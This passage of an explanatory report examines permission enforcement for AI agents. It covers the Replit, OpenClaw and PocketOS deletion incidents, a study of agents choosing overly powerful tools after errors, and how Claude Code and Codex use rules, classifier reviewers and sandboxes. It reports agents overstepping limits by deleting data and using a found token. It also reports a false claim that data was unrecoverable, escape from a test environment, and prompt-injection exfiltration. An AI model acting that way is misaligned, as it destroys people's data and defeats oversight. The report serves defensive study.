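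The summary also refers to more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but this number appears to count stops rather than cars. The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stops of at least two minutes among just over 800 cars that entered the affected area, or about two per car. The city could document the effects on its own crews, but the explanation for the backlog comes from Waymo, which declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

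### How a queue forms

A company can share a few assistants among many cars because the cars usually need help at different times. At the hearing, Waymo reported 70 remote assistants and about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That ratio can be ample on an ordinary day but far too low when one event causes hundreds of cars to need help with the same problem at once.

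Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 taxis share ten assistants, who each take half a minute to answer a request. Together the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each taxi sends one request an hour, so ten requests arrive each minute and hardly any taxi has to wait.

In a power cut, each taxi asks after every 20 minutes of driving. If all 600 were driving, they would make 30 requests a minute, ten more than the assistants can answer, so stopped taxis start to accumulate. A stopped taxi makes no new requests, which eventually limits the queue. It stops growing when the number of taxis still driving, *D*, makes only as many requests as the assistants can answer:

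D / 20 = 20, so D = 400.

The other 200 taxis are standing still. Since the assistants release 20 a minute, each stop lasts 200 / 20 = 10 minutes on average. Each driving taxi sends requests three times as often as usual, but the typical delay has risen twentyfold, from half a minute to ten minutes.

Stopped taxis can then make the delay worse. If the traffic around them makes each case harder to judge and an answer takes a minute, the assistants can release only ten taxis a minute. The numbers then level off at 200 taxis driving and 400 stopped, each for an average of 40 minutes. According to a post from Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law, some of the Waymo cars were blocking one another. Assistants may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car separately.

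The queue also blocked other ways to get help. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie reached the company quickly, but only by contacting its executives directly.

### What Waymo changed

In the invented example, doubling the number of assistants or halving the number of requests would prevent the backlog. Telling assistants to answer faster could also shorten it, but they would check less carefully, as happens with approval fatigue.

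Waymo told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline staff further and begun to sort problems by priority. It would not say how many people it had added. To deal with the requests, it also began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively".

This second change resembles pre-delegation, because the car can act on its own judgement more often once Waymo has told it about a power cut. It suits this kind of emergency well because most of the cars' requests had the same cause, so confirming the power cut could settle many of them. Dallaire's requests from Rwanda, by contrast, competed with separate crises for headquarters' attention. However, cars will make some crossings that an assistant would have stopped. This matters more if assistants had often corrected cars at dark signals,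 but Waymo did not say in its account how often they had.

Neither change settles what a car should do while it waits. Waymo's cars stayed at the junction and caused more obstruction the longer they waited. Moving to the kerb if no answer came within a set time would have reduced the obstruction, but the same rule would have been dangerous in the Cruise taxi's case. A sensible time limit would therefore have to depend on why the car had stopped, with no automatic movement after a collision.

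California has instead set a time limit for the company's staff. From July 2026, a state law requires companies that run driverless cars to let emergency crews reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. This helps a fire engine stuck behind one taxi, but the person who answers still has to get the taxi moving. At the hearing, the fire department's deputy chief said that remote operators sometimes could not move the car, and firefighters had to move it themselves.

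Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman's view that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power and phone service and damage roads all at once, so a permission written for dark traffic lights would cover only part of the problem. Less extreme events can also cause trouble. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars made severe holiday traffic in San Francisco worse the following summer, and that Lurie contacted the state about what it could do.

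## AI agents that deleted company data and email: limits stated but not enforced

In three incidents in 2025 and 2026, AI agents deleted data after people had told them to get permission before doing anything destructive. One agent deleted a company's business records, another a researcher's email, and the third a company's database and its backups. No software made the agents wait for permission, whereas Waymo's software held its taxis at dark junctions until a remote assistant answered their requests for help.

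### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent builds software from requests in ordinary language. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which Fortune (2025) describes as a measure to prevent any change to live systems. According to Analytics India Magazine, the agent's instruction file also ruled out changes "without explicit permission". SaaStr counts eleven further warnings in capital letters.

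The agent could still write to the production database, which held the live data. Lemkin had assumed it was experimenting on a separate copy, but the app used the same database for experiments and live data. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. It later wrote that it had "panicked". A model produces such an explanation on request, after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent ran the commands.

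The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded, as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes, but the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation about it. On 20 July the agent broke the freeze again, seconds after Lemkin complained publicly that there was no way to enforce one.

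Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can read only a copy of it. Masad also promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed the mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

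### OpenClaw and the lost instruction

OpenClaw is an agent that people connect to their email, calendar and other accounts. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Her mail account didn't require her approval for deletions, so the agent could delete messages by running a command.

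This arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier material because the model's working memory is full. She said that her instruction was lost at this step. The agent still had its task and its access, and because the limit existed only as an instruction, nothing was left to enforce it. A monitor that denies by default would have kept refusing even after the instruction was lost.

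Willison (2026) transcribes a screenshot of what followed, including a command labelled "Nuclear option" to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down its processes. TechBriefly (2026) puts the loss at more than 200 emails. Many mail systems let users recover trashed messages for a while, but it is unclear whether Yue got hers back.

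Yue called it a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). If the small inbox never filled the agent's memory, it could not have revealed this failure, just as small power cuts had not revealed the weakness in Waymo's remote checks. Compaction may not fully explain it. Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she thought she might have missed something.

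The agent apologised and saved a rule to its memory that it must get explicit approval before acting. A saved rule may survive compaction better than a message in a conversation, but it is still an instructed limit. OpenClaw's developers extended a firmer control, the list of phrases that the software recognises as an order to halt. OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026) for version 2026.2.24 adds "please stop", "stop openclaw" and similar phrases, though it does not mention Yue. A worried user may still type something that is not on the list. For example, one of Yue's messages that evening asked the agent what was going on.

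### PocketOS and the token for web domains

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a coding agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026. The agent, made by Cursor and running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where the company tests changes. When its login details did not match what the system expected, the agent searched for another way in, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to tell the cloud provider, Railway, to delete a storage volume. Deleting the volume, which held the production database and its backups, took nine seconds.

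The agent had been working under at least two relevant rules. It was never to guess, and it was not to run destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The second rule's wording did not cover deleting a storage volume, but its purpose clearly did. When asked to explain itself, the agent quoted both rules and wrote that deleting a volume was far worse than the examples in the second. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The agent's answer suggests that the rules were in its working memory all along. If so, PocketOS's problem was different from Yue's, and repeating the rules would not have solved it.

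PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it had authority over everything in the company's Railway account. Crane complained that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could limit a token to one project, or even one environment within it. But Abdelwahab concedes that the process did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the token too much access. PC Gamer quotes PocketOS admitting that it should not have kept a production key on its computer.

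Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used an older programming interface that deleted the volume immediately. As at Kunduz, the safeguard lacked complete mediation because one route bypassed it.

For more than 30 hours, Crane did not know whether Railway could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars whose bookings had vanished. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports confirmation from both companies that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive reaching Crane. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions by every route and also delays the deletion of backups.

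### What the systems checked

The mail system and the two databases did not receive the agents' instructions. They accepted any command with valid credentials, so the credentials determined what the agents could do. The same deletions would have gone through without any instructions, but withdrawing the agents' access to live data would have blocked all three.

Lemkin and Crane had also misread this list. Lemkin believed the agent's database was separate from the live one, and Crane believed the token could only manage domains. Yue presumably knew that her agent could delete mail and relied on the instruction to prevent it. To find out what an agent can do, an owner should therefore test its keys and accounts before reading its instructions.

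The developer Patrick Lambert built a personal assistant on this principle. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) explains that the software around the model treats every tool as able to change something unless the tool is marked read-only. The model can only queue calls to tools without that mark. Each queued call appears in a box on the user's screen, and if the user approves it within ten minutes, it runs exactly as shown. The table compares this with the limits that Replit and Railway introduced.

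| Enforced limit | Loss it could have prevented | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent can only read a copy of the live database | SaaStr's records | The agent removes a column from the test database, and the owner approves the same change to the live one |
| Railway delays every deletion by 48 hours | PocketOS's data | Nobody notices the deletion in time |
| Lambert's assistant holds every change for approval | Yue's emails | The user approves a change without reading it |

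Lambert says a control like his would have stopped both the OpenClaw and the PocketOS deletions. That is right if the control covers general-purpose commands, because the PocketOS agent sent an ordinary web request instead of using a special tool for deleting volumes. But coding agents run such commands all day, and asking users to approve each one would soon cause approval fatigue. Lambert's assistant asks fewer questions by grouping up to six identical calls, and it doesn't make changes in the background. A coding agent would need to distinguish more finely between commands or have an automated reviewer judge them.

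### Choosing more power than a task needs

In the Replit and PocketOS cases, the agent took a drastic step after something unexpected got in its way. Anecdotes cannot show how common this behavior is. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested for it with eleven models in 544 simulated scenarios, covering work such as managing databases, health care and government administration. Each scenario offered three tools with modest permissions and three with broader ones, such as administrator access, but any of the six could do the job alone. Two models judged whether each tool was sufficient, and the researchers kept a tool only if both agreed. One of the judges, GPT-5.2, was also among the eleven models tested. Human reviewers then discarded any scenario in which they found a modest tool inadequate.

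The first call to each modest tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call to the same tool would succeed. The powerful tools always worked on the first call. An agent had up to five turns, and the researchers counted it as failing if it used a powerful tool before trying all three modest ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small models that anyone can download. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Most models were more likely to use administrator powers or skip a safety check than to act on people or systems the task didn't involve.

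Agents chose powerful tools far more often after an error. GPT-5.2 chose one at the outset in only five scenarios, after trying one modest tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35, so about nine in ten of these choices followed an error. In one scenario, an agent running a small model had to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment service was briefly unavailable and returned an error message with an instruction to retry. The agent instead used an administrator's tool that bypassed all the course's entry checks.

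The agents were allowed to use all six tools, so the study measures a preference for powerful tools, not disobedience. The simulation was also unusually favorable to those tools, which never failed or had harmful consequences. Its rates don't measure how often a deployed agent would delete a database, and the models tested are older than the best ones of late 2026. But the pattern after errors fits what happened at PocketOS, where the agent looked for a key with broader access after a login failed.

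### How far prompting and training helped

Yang and colleagues told three small Qwen models to prefer the tool with the fewest permissions and to try others at the same permission level before moving up. The instruction lowered the rate, but it had less effect once tools began to fail, when it mattered most.

Ordinary safety training did not reliably stop models from using needlessly powerful tools on legitimate requests either. The researchers trained two other small models to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of needlessly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's use of such tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%.

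Training aimed directly at the problem worked better. The Qwen models first learned from 1,994 examples of agents comparing permissions and retrying modest tools. They then practised in simulations that gave a reward of 1 for finishing with modest tools, 0.3 for using a powerful one after trying all the others, and −1 for using it too soon. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. A smaller model that reasons at length before acting had the lowest final rate, 18.9%. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

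This improvement warrants caution for two reasons. In the practice simulations, as in the test, a modest tool failed once and then worked, so the models may partly have learned that retrying works. Training can also over-restrict a model, as a list can, but a modest tool was always sufficient in the test, so it could not show whether the trained models would still use a powerful tool when a task required one.

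### Why restraint still matters

A model that still tries to use too much power in 18.9% of test cases should not have the key to a company's only database. Crane concluded that safety rules in a model's instructions are only advisory, and that enforcement belongs in the systems the agent calls. The incidents support this but also show its weakness, because someone has to think of each route to harm before closing it. PocketOS did not foresee that an agent would search its files for a key, and Railway had protected its website but left the older route open. In July 2026 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment meant to contain them, as the evaluation organisation METR described in August.

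An agent with a fixed set of tools can still misuse one of them, as Ruth's did when it sent the salary file to an address she had approved. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in claiming that such an agent cannot "go rogue". A restrained agent would be more likely to stop and ask when a query came back empty or a login failed, including in situations that no list mentions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts something destructive in one task out of 1,000, and the enforced limits miss one attempt in 50. Harm then occurs in one task out of 50,000. Training that halves the number of attempts would halve the harm, even with the same limits. This calculation assumes that the agent finds gaps in the limits only by chance. An agent that looks for another route after each refusal will find gaps more often, so the real risk would be higher.

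Enforcement could even encourage such searching, because every enforced limit produces refusals. This is an extrapolation, since Yang and colleagues tested temporary errors rather than refusals, but Feaver warned of the same tendency in military subordinates. Reprimands can discourage it in people, but agents have to be trained not to do it. That training will be easier if each refusal includes instructions for requesting the missing permission.

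## Permission lists in Claude Code and Codex

The agents that deleted company data and email had instructions to wait for permission, but no software enforced those instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding agents, can enforce limits in three ways. Written rules allow or block particular commands. A sandbox, a restricted area for running code, limits what a command can reach. A reviewer, a person or a second model, decides on actions that the rules and sandbox leave open. Both companies have published data on how people used these controls, and many users had permitted far more than their work required.

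### How the three controls fit together

Coding agents do much of their work by typing commands into a shell, a text interface for running programs. Anthropic documents three kinds of rule for these commands in Claude Code. An allow rule lets a command run without asking the user, an ask rule makes the software ask first, and a deny rule blocks the command. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. An allow rule therefore cannot make an exception to a deny rule. If a company denies every command for its cloud service but allows the one that lists stored files, the listing command is still blocked.

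Codex has the same three decisions, which OpenAI's *Rules* calls allow, prompt and forbidden. Codex compares the beginning of a command with each rule and applies the strictest rule that matches. Both products split simple chains of commands and check each part, so permission for a harmless command does not cover a deletion added after it. Whoever writes a Codex rule can attach examples of commands the rule should and should not match. Codex checks these examples when it loads the rule, which can reveal a mistake before the agent uses the rule.

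Claude Code's mode determines what happens to commands that no rule covers. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user about most of them. A stricter mode for automated jobs refuses every call that would otherwise need a prompt, which makes the list default-deny. The bypassPermissions mode is default-allow, since it runs almost everything that no deny rule blocks. Allow rules have no effect in that mode.

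The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits while a command runs, so they apply however the command is worded. Codex uses a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can normally write only to the project's folder and have no network access, and Codex must ask before exceeding these limits. The written rules mainly decide which commands may run outside the sandbox. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but users have to turn it on.

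Companies can set rules that their staff cannot loosen. In Claude Code, as under the US rules of engagement, a lower level cannot lift a restriction that a higher one has set. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described how it sets such rules for its own engineers. Their agents must work inside the sandbox. The agents may contact a few listed domains, need approval for unfamiliar ones, and cannot reach one text-sharing site at all.

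### A narrow rule and a broad one

The Claude Code rule `Bash(npm test)` allows one exact command in the Bash shell, which runs a software project's automated tests. The rule `Bash(python:*)` allows every command that begins with "python". Although this rule names only one tool, it lets the agent write and run programs that can do almost anything the user could do on the computer, including deleting files or sending data to a stranger.

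Even the narrow rule can permit more than its author expects, because the agent can often edit the project's test files before running them. Someone reading the rule therefore can't tell everything the permitted command will do.

Deny rules are weaker for a different reason. They match the text of a command, and a differently written command can often start the same program. Anthropic therefore warns that a deny rule is not a security boundary around a program. This supports Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for listing what is permitted, because when an allow rule misses a variant, the only result is an unnecessary prompt.

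Many limits cannot be expressed as command patterns. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers wrote in prose for Claude Code. An automated classifier estimated that the product's built-in controls covered 16.6% of them, and comparison with human judgements suggested that this estimate was too high. A command pattern cannot express a rule against saving secrets in a project's history, for example, because it does not inspect what the files contain.

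### What users did with their lists

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. The article adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for Python or similar languages that allowed practically the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks.

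Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of rule writers, about half of rule writers did, which is roughly a quarter of all active users. Very broad rules were common in either case, and Anthropic says their use was growing.

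OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed all commands beginning with "python". One person's settings always let Codex start another copy of itself without any checks. The paper gives no percentage, so nobody can compare the two companies directly. These users worked at an AI company, which makes it less likely that they didn't know what such a rule permits.

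A more likely reason is that prompts interrupt work. A developer who has approved twenty Python commands in an afternoon can end the interruptions by adding one line to a settings file. Claude Code's prompts also offer a "don't ask again" option. For shell commands, this option creates a standing authority, a saved rule that still applies in later sessions. Anthropic found that 62% of users had chosen this option for a shell command or used the bypass mode.

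Restricting an agent too much can therefore lead users to permit too much. The original settings required approval for so many harmless actions that users removed the checks on harmful ones too. Feaver described similar workarounds in the armed forces, but the person who works around a coding agent's restrictions is often the one they are supposed to protect.

### Measuring approval fatigue

Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. An approval rate of 97% therefore does not show that people have stopped paying attention. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of requests. Anthropic also points out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that users read plans more carefully, but they can also reject a plan because they want a different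 design.

A better way to measure attention is to show people a command they ought to reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

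Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered at least 50 prompts. This difference is consistent with approval fatigue, but it may be partly because the testers who reached 50 prompts were quicker to click from the start.

Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a person had approved. People blocked only six that the classifier had allowed. If the testers had behaved the same way alongside the classifier, together they would have stopped 943 commands. A tired person would therefore have added almost nothing as a second check, and 110 dangerous commands would have passed both.

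The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own code, so they had little to lose from a deletion. Developers may be more careful with a live database. The study also measured clearly dangerous commands, which are easier to judge than commands that are dangerous only because the user did not want them. Anthropic designed and paid for the study, and published it to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for these weaknesses to explain fully.

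Experienced users may supervise an agent by interrupting it when needed instead of approving each action. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that they approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This lets them concentrate on the moments when the agent seems to be going wrong. It fails if the damage is done before they notice, as might happen with something as fast as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

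### Replacing the person with a classifier

OpenAI released its automated reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. Anthropic first offered its version, auto mode, as a research preview, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. Anthropic's current documentation lists it as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on all plans, though companies and users can choose another.

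In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's written rules. It then lets through read-only actions and most edits to files in the project, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. Auto mode suspends broad rules such as `Bash(python:*)` because they would let the commands most able to do damage bypass the classifier. Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` still apply.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the action before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had been "overeager", meaning it had gone beyond what the user wanted.

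| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. The 0.4% rate means about 40 unnecessary blocks in 10,000 actions. The 17% rate is much less certain because it represents only about nine of 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed.

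Codex's reviewer considers only requests to leave the sandbox. In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and the reviewer considered the other 720. It approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a test, but OpenAI generated the test cases artificially, so the result is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 83%.

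An agent that is refused permission may look for another way to get the same result. Both products try to prevent this by telling the agent why it was refused and instructing it not to work around the refusal. Codex also ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Both products treat a missing answer from the automated reviewer as a refusal, so an unanswered request cannot become a permission, as it did in Rwanda.

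Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work. Because the sample contained only flagged sessions, the percentages do not show how often either mode causes harm in ordinary use.

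Deliberate attacks are a harder test than an overeager agent. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the classifier, and the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a classifier, so the models themselves provided most of the protection in that test.

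### Why the classifier misjudges consent

Anthropic examined the overeager actions that its classifier had missed and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. The classifier detected the force-push but treated the general request as permission for it. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one.

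Consent is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and people also find it hard to apply. Anthropic tried to correct the errors by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried made the results worse overall. According to its current documentation, users must now be more specific. Saying "you can force-push" lifts a block only if the user also names the branch of code that the agent may overwrite. The approval normally covers one action.

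If a user writes a prohibition in the conversation, such as "don't push", the classifier should block matching actions until that user lifts it. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so the prohibition can be lost if compaction removes the message, as Summer Yue believed had happened with OpenClaw. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

The classifier's limited information makes consent harder to judge. It receives the user's messages and most of the agent's proposed calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic left these out so that neither a persuasive agent nor instructions hidden in a web page could influence the decision. If the agent tries to cancel a job on a shared computer, the classifier may therefore be unable to tell whose job it is. Codex's reviewer does receive tool results and can look things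 up.

An independent test suggests that information of this kind helps only if someone has first stated what the agent may do. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files linked to a range of work tickets. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only that user's files, but the user did not state this limit. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the permission checker approved.

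Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions (54%) that went beyond the benchmark's limits. Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's 28 of 35 (80%). These results are much worse than the companies' own, but the test was harsher. In 132 of the 143 cases, the action broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so a careful person with the same information could have approved many of them.

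The researchers then added to each request a sentence stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could affect. They gave the checkers the same recorded actions again, with and without the sentence.

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, without and with the sentence | Permitted actions blocked, without and with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
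| Codex | 92%, then 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

Both kinds of error fell because the sentence gave the checkers better information, as Fogarty's proposals would have done for ships' crews. The rates without the sentence differ slightly from those in the original runs because the checkers did not always make the same decision about the same action. Claude Code's checker wrongly approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions, whereas a written rule would have given the same answer each time.

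Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing sentence. Codex and Qwen Code did not improve, and Claude Code appeared to improve only because the stronger model refused to answer the second-stage requests and the software counted each refusal as a block. Facts about the files or jobs did not reduce misses overall on their own either. When nine models were tested with the same procedure, the miss rate was 58% with the usual information and 62% with tool results added. Adding the sentence to the usual information lowered the rate to 9%, and adding both the sentence and tool results lowered it to 2%. Telling the checker that a file belongs to a colleague helps only if it has also been told that colleagues' files are off limits.

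The agents also did better when they repeated the tasks with the sentence in the request, and none of them proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. This is close to a best case, because the researchers took each sentence from the same rules they used to score the answers. Real users would have to think of the limit themselves, and Jason Lemkin's experience with Replit shows that an agent can ignore a limit the user has stated clearly.

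### What a sandbox adds and costs

Anthropic says that adding a sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. This figure doesn't measure harm, but fewer prompts may also improve safety. In Anthropic's study, testers stopped just 5% of dangerous commands after their first 50 prompts, and an 84% reduction would cut a session of 100 prompts to 16. The remaining prompts would also matter more, because most would be about actions that cross the sandbox's boundary.

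A sandbox can also stop actions that a reviewer has good reason to approve. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send the colleague's login credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that checks whether the user asked for an action would have been little help, because the user had supplied the instruction. A limit on which files or servers the agent could reach would have blocked the transfer whatever the prompt contained.

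Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent can send away any secret it can read, and without the file limit, it can change the system in ways that let it escape the sandbox. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer by default, including files that contain credentials. Users have to list the ones they want to protect.

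The main drawback of a sandbox is that some ordinary tools do not work inside it. Docker, a common program for packaging and running software, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, and many programs that connect to databases cannot get through its network filter. Users can exempt such tools, but an exempted command runs with the user's full access. Claude can also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. If an allow rule covers the command, manual mode permits the retry without a prompt, so a rule as broad as `Bash(python:*)` can weaken the sandbox as well as the approval process. An administrator can turn these retries off, but more commands will then fail.

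The sandbox covers shell commands, but Claude's file-editing tools and many added services run outside it. A sandboxed command can still delete the project's own files. If the software that the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox.

Stronger isolation causes other problems. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer inside the user's own. Companies' security software could not monitor what happened inside it. In the first version, a fault during the virtual machine's startup also made the whole product unusable, so Anthropic moved the part that interacts with the user out of the virtual machine.

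### An allowed destination grants every function there

Cowork also showed that a sandbox can enforce its list correctly and still let data out. Its network filter allowed connections to Anthropic's service because the product could not work without them. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was on its list.

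Anthropic concluded that each entry on the list was better understood as a "capability grant", which permits every function the agent can reach at that destination. It had previously thought of the entries as places the agent could contact, but allowing its own service had also allowed uploads to any customer's account. Ruth's permission to write to Daniel had the same weakness, because it covered sending a salary file as well as an ordinary message. A rule that allows Python likewise allows everything a Python program can do.

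A short list therefore doesn't show that an agent is tightly confined. One entry for a large code-hosting site may let an agent do more than twenty entries for services that only return weather forecasts. A sandbox with no network access might have stopped the PocketOS agent's request to Railway, but a company that uses Railway every day might well have put it on the list. That entry would have allowed the deletion too.

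Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a filter that lets a request through only if it carries the credentials of the user's own session. Anthropic could do this because it runs the service and understood its requests. A customer who allows another company's service may have no such check, and has to find out what the agent could do there before adding the service to the list.

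## Allowlists written for each task: Progent and related experiments

The permission rules in Claude Code and Codex usually carry over from one task to the next, so they tend to accumulate the permissions that each task has needed. Researchers have tried writing a new allowlist for each task instead. In one such system, Progent, a language model writes the list and a separate program checks every change to it.

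### Why one list does not fit every task

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where developers store and share code. With one common kind of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two tools, both read-only. The extra access is dangerous because malicious instructions can exploit it. One such instruction in a public repository reportedly led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

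A token that could only read the one repository would have prevented that attack. But the user might next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and then to work on a different repository. A list that covers all three requests gives each one more access than it needs, but a list written for the first would block the second. People mostly choose the broad list. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more access than they needed.

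### How Progent changes a list during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checking program between the agent and its tools, like the monitor in front of Ruth's mail system. Each rule names a tool and can set conditions on the values in a call, such as the recipient of a message. Prohibitions override permissions, and the checker refuses any call that no rule covers. Unlike Ruth's list, Progent's starts small and changes as the agent learns more about its task.

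In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from alice@gmail.com with the subject "TODOs for the week". A language model writes the first list from this request alone. Its only entry lets the agent search for emails with that sender and subject. The agent's first call is this search, so the checker allows it.

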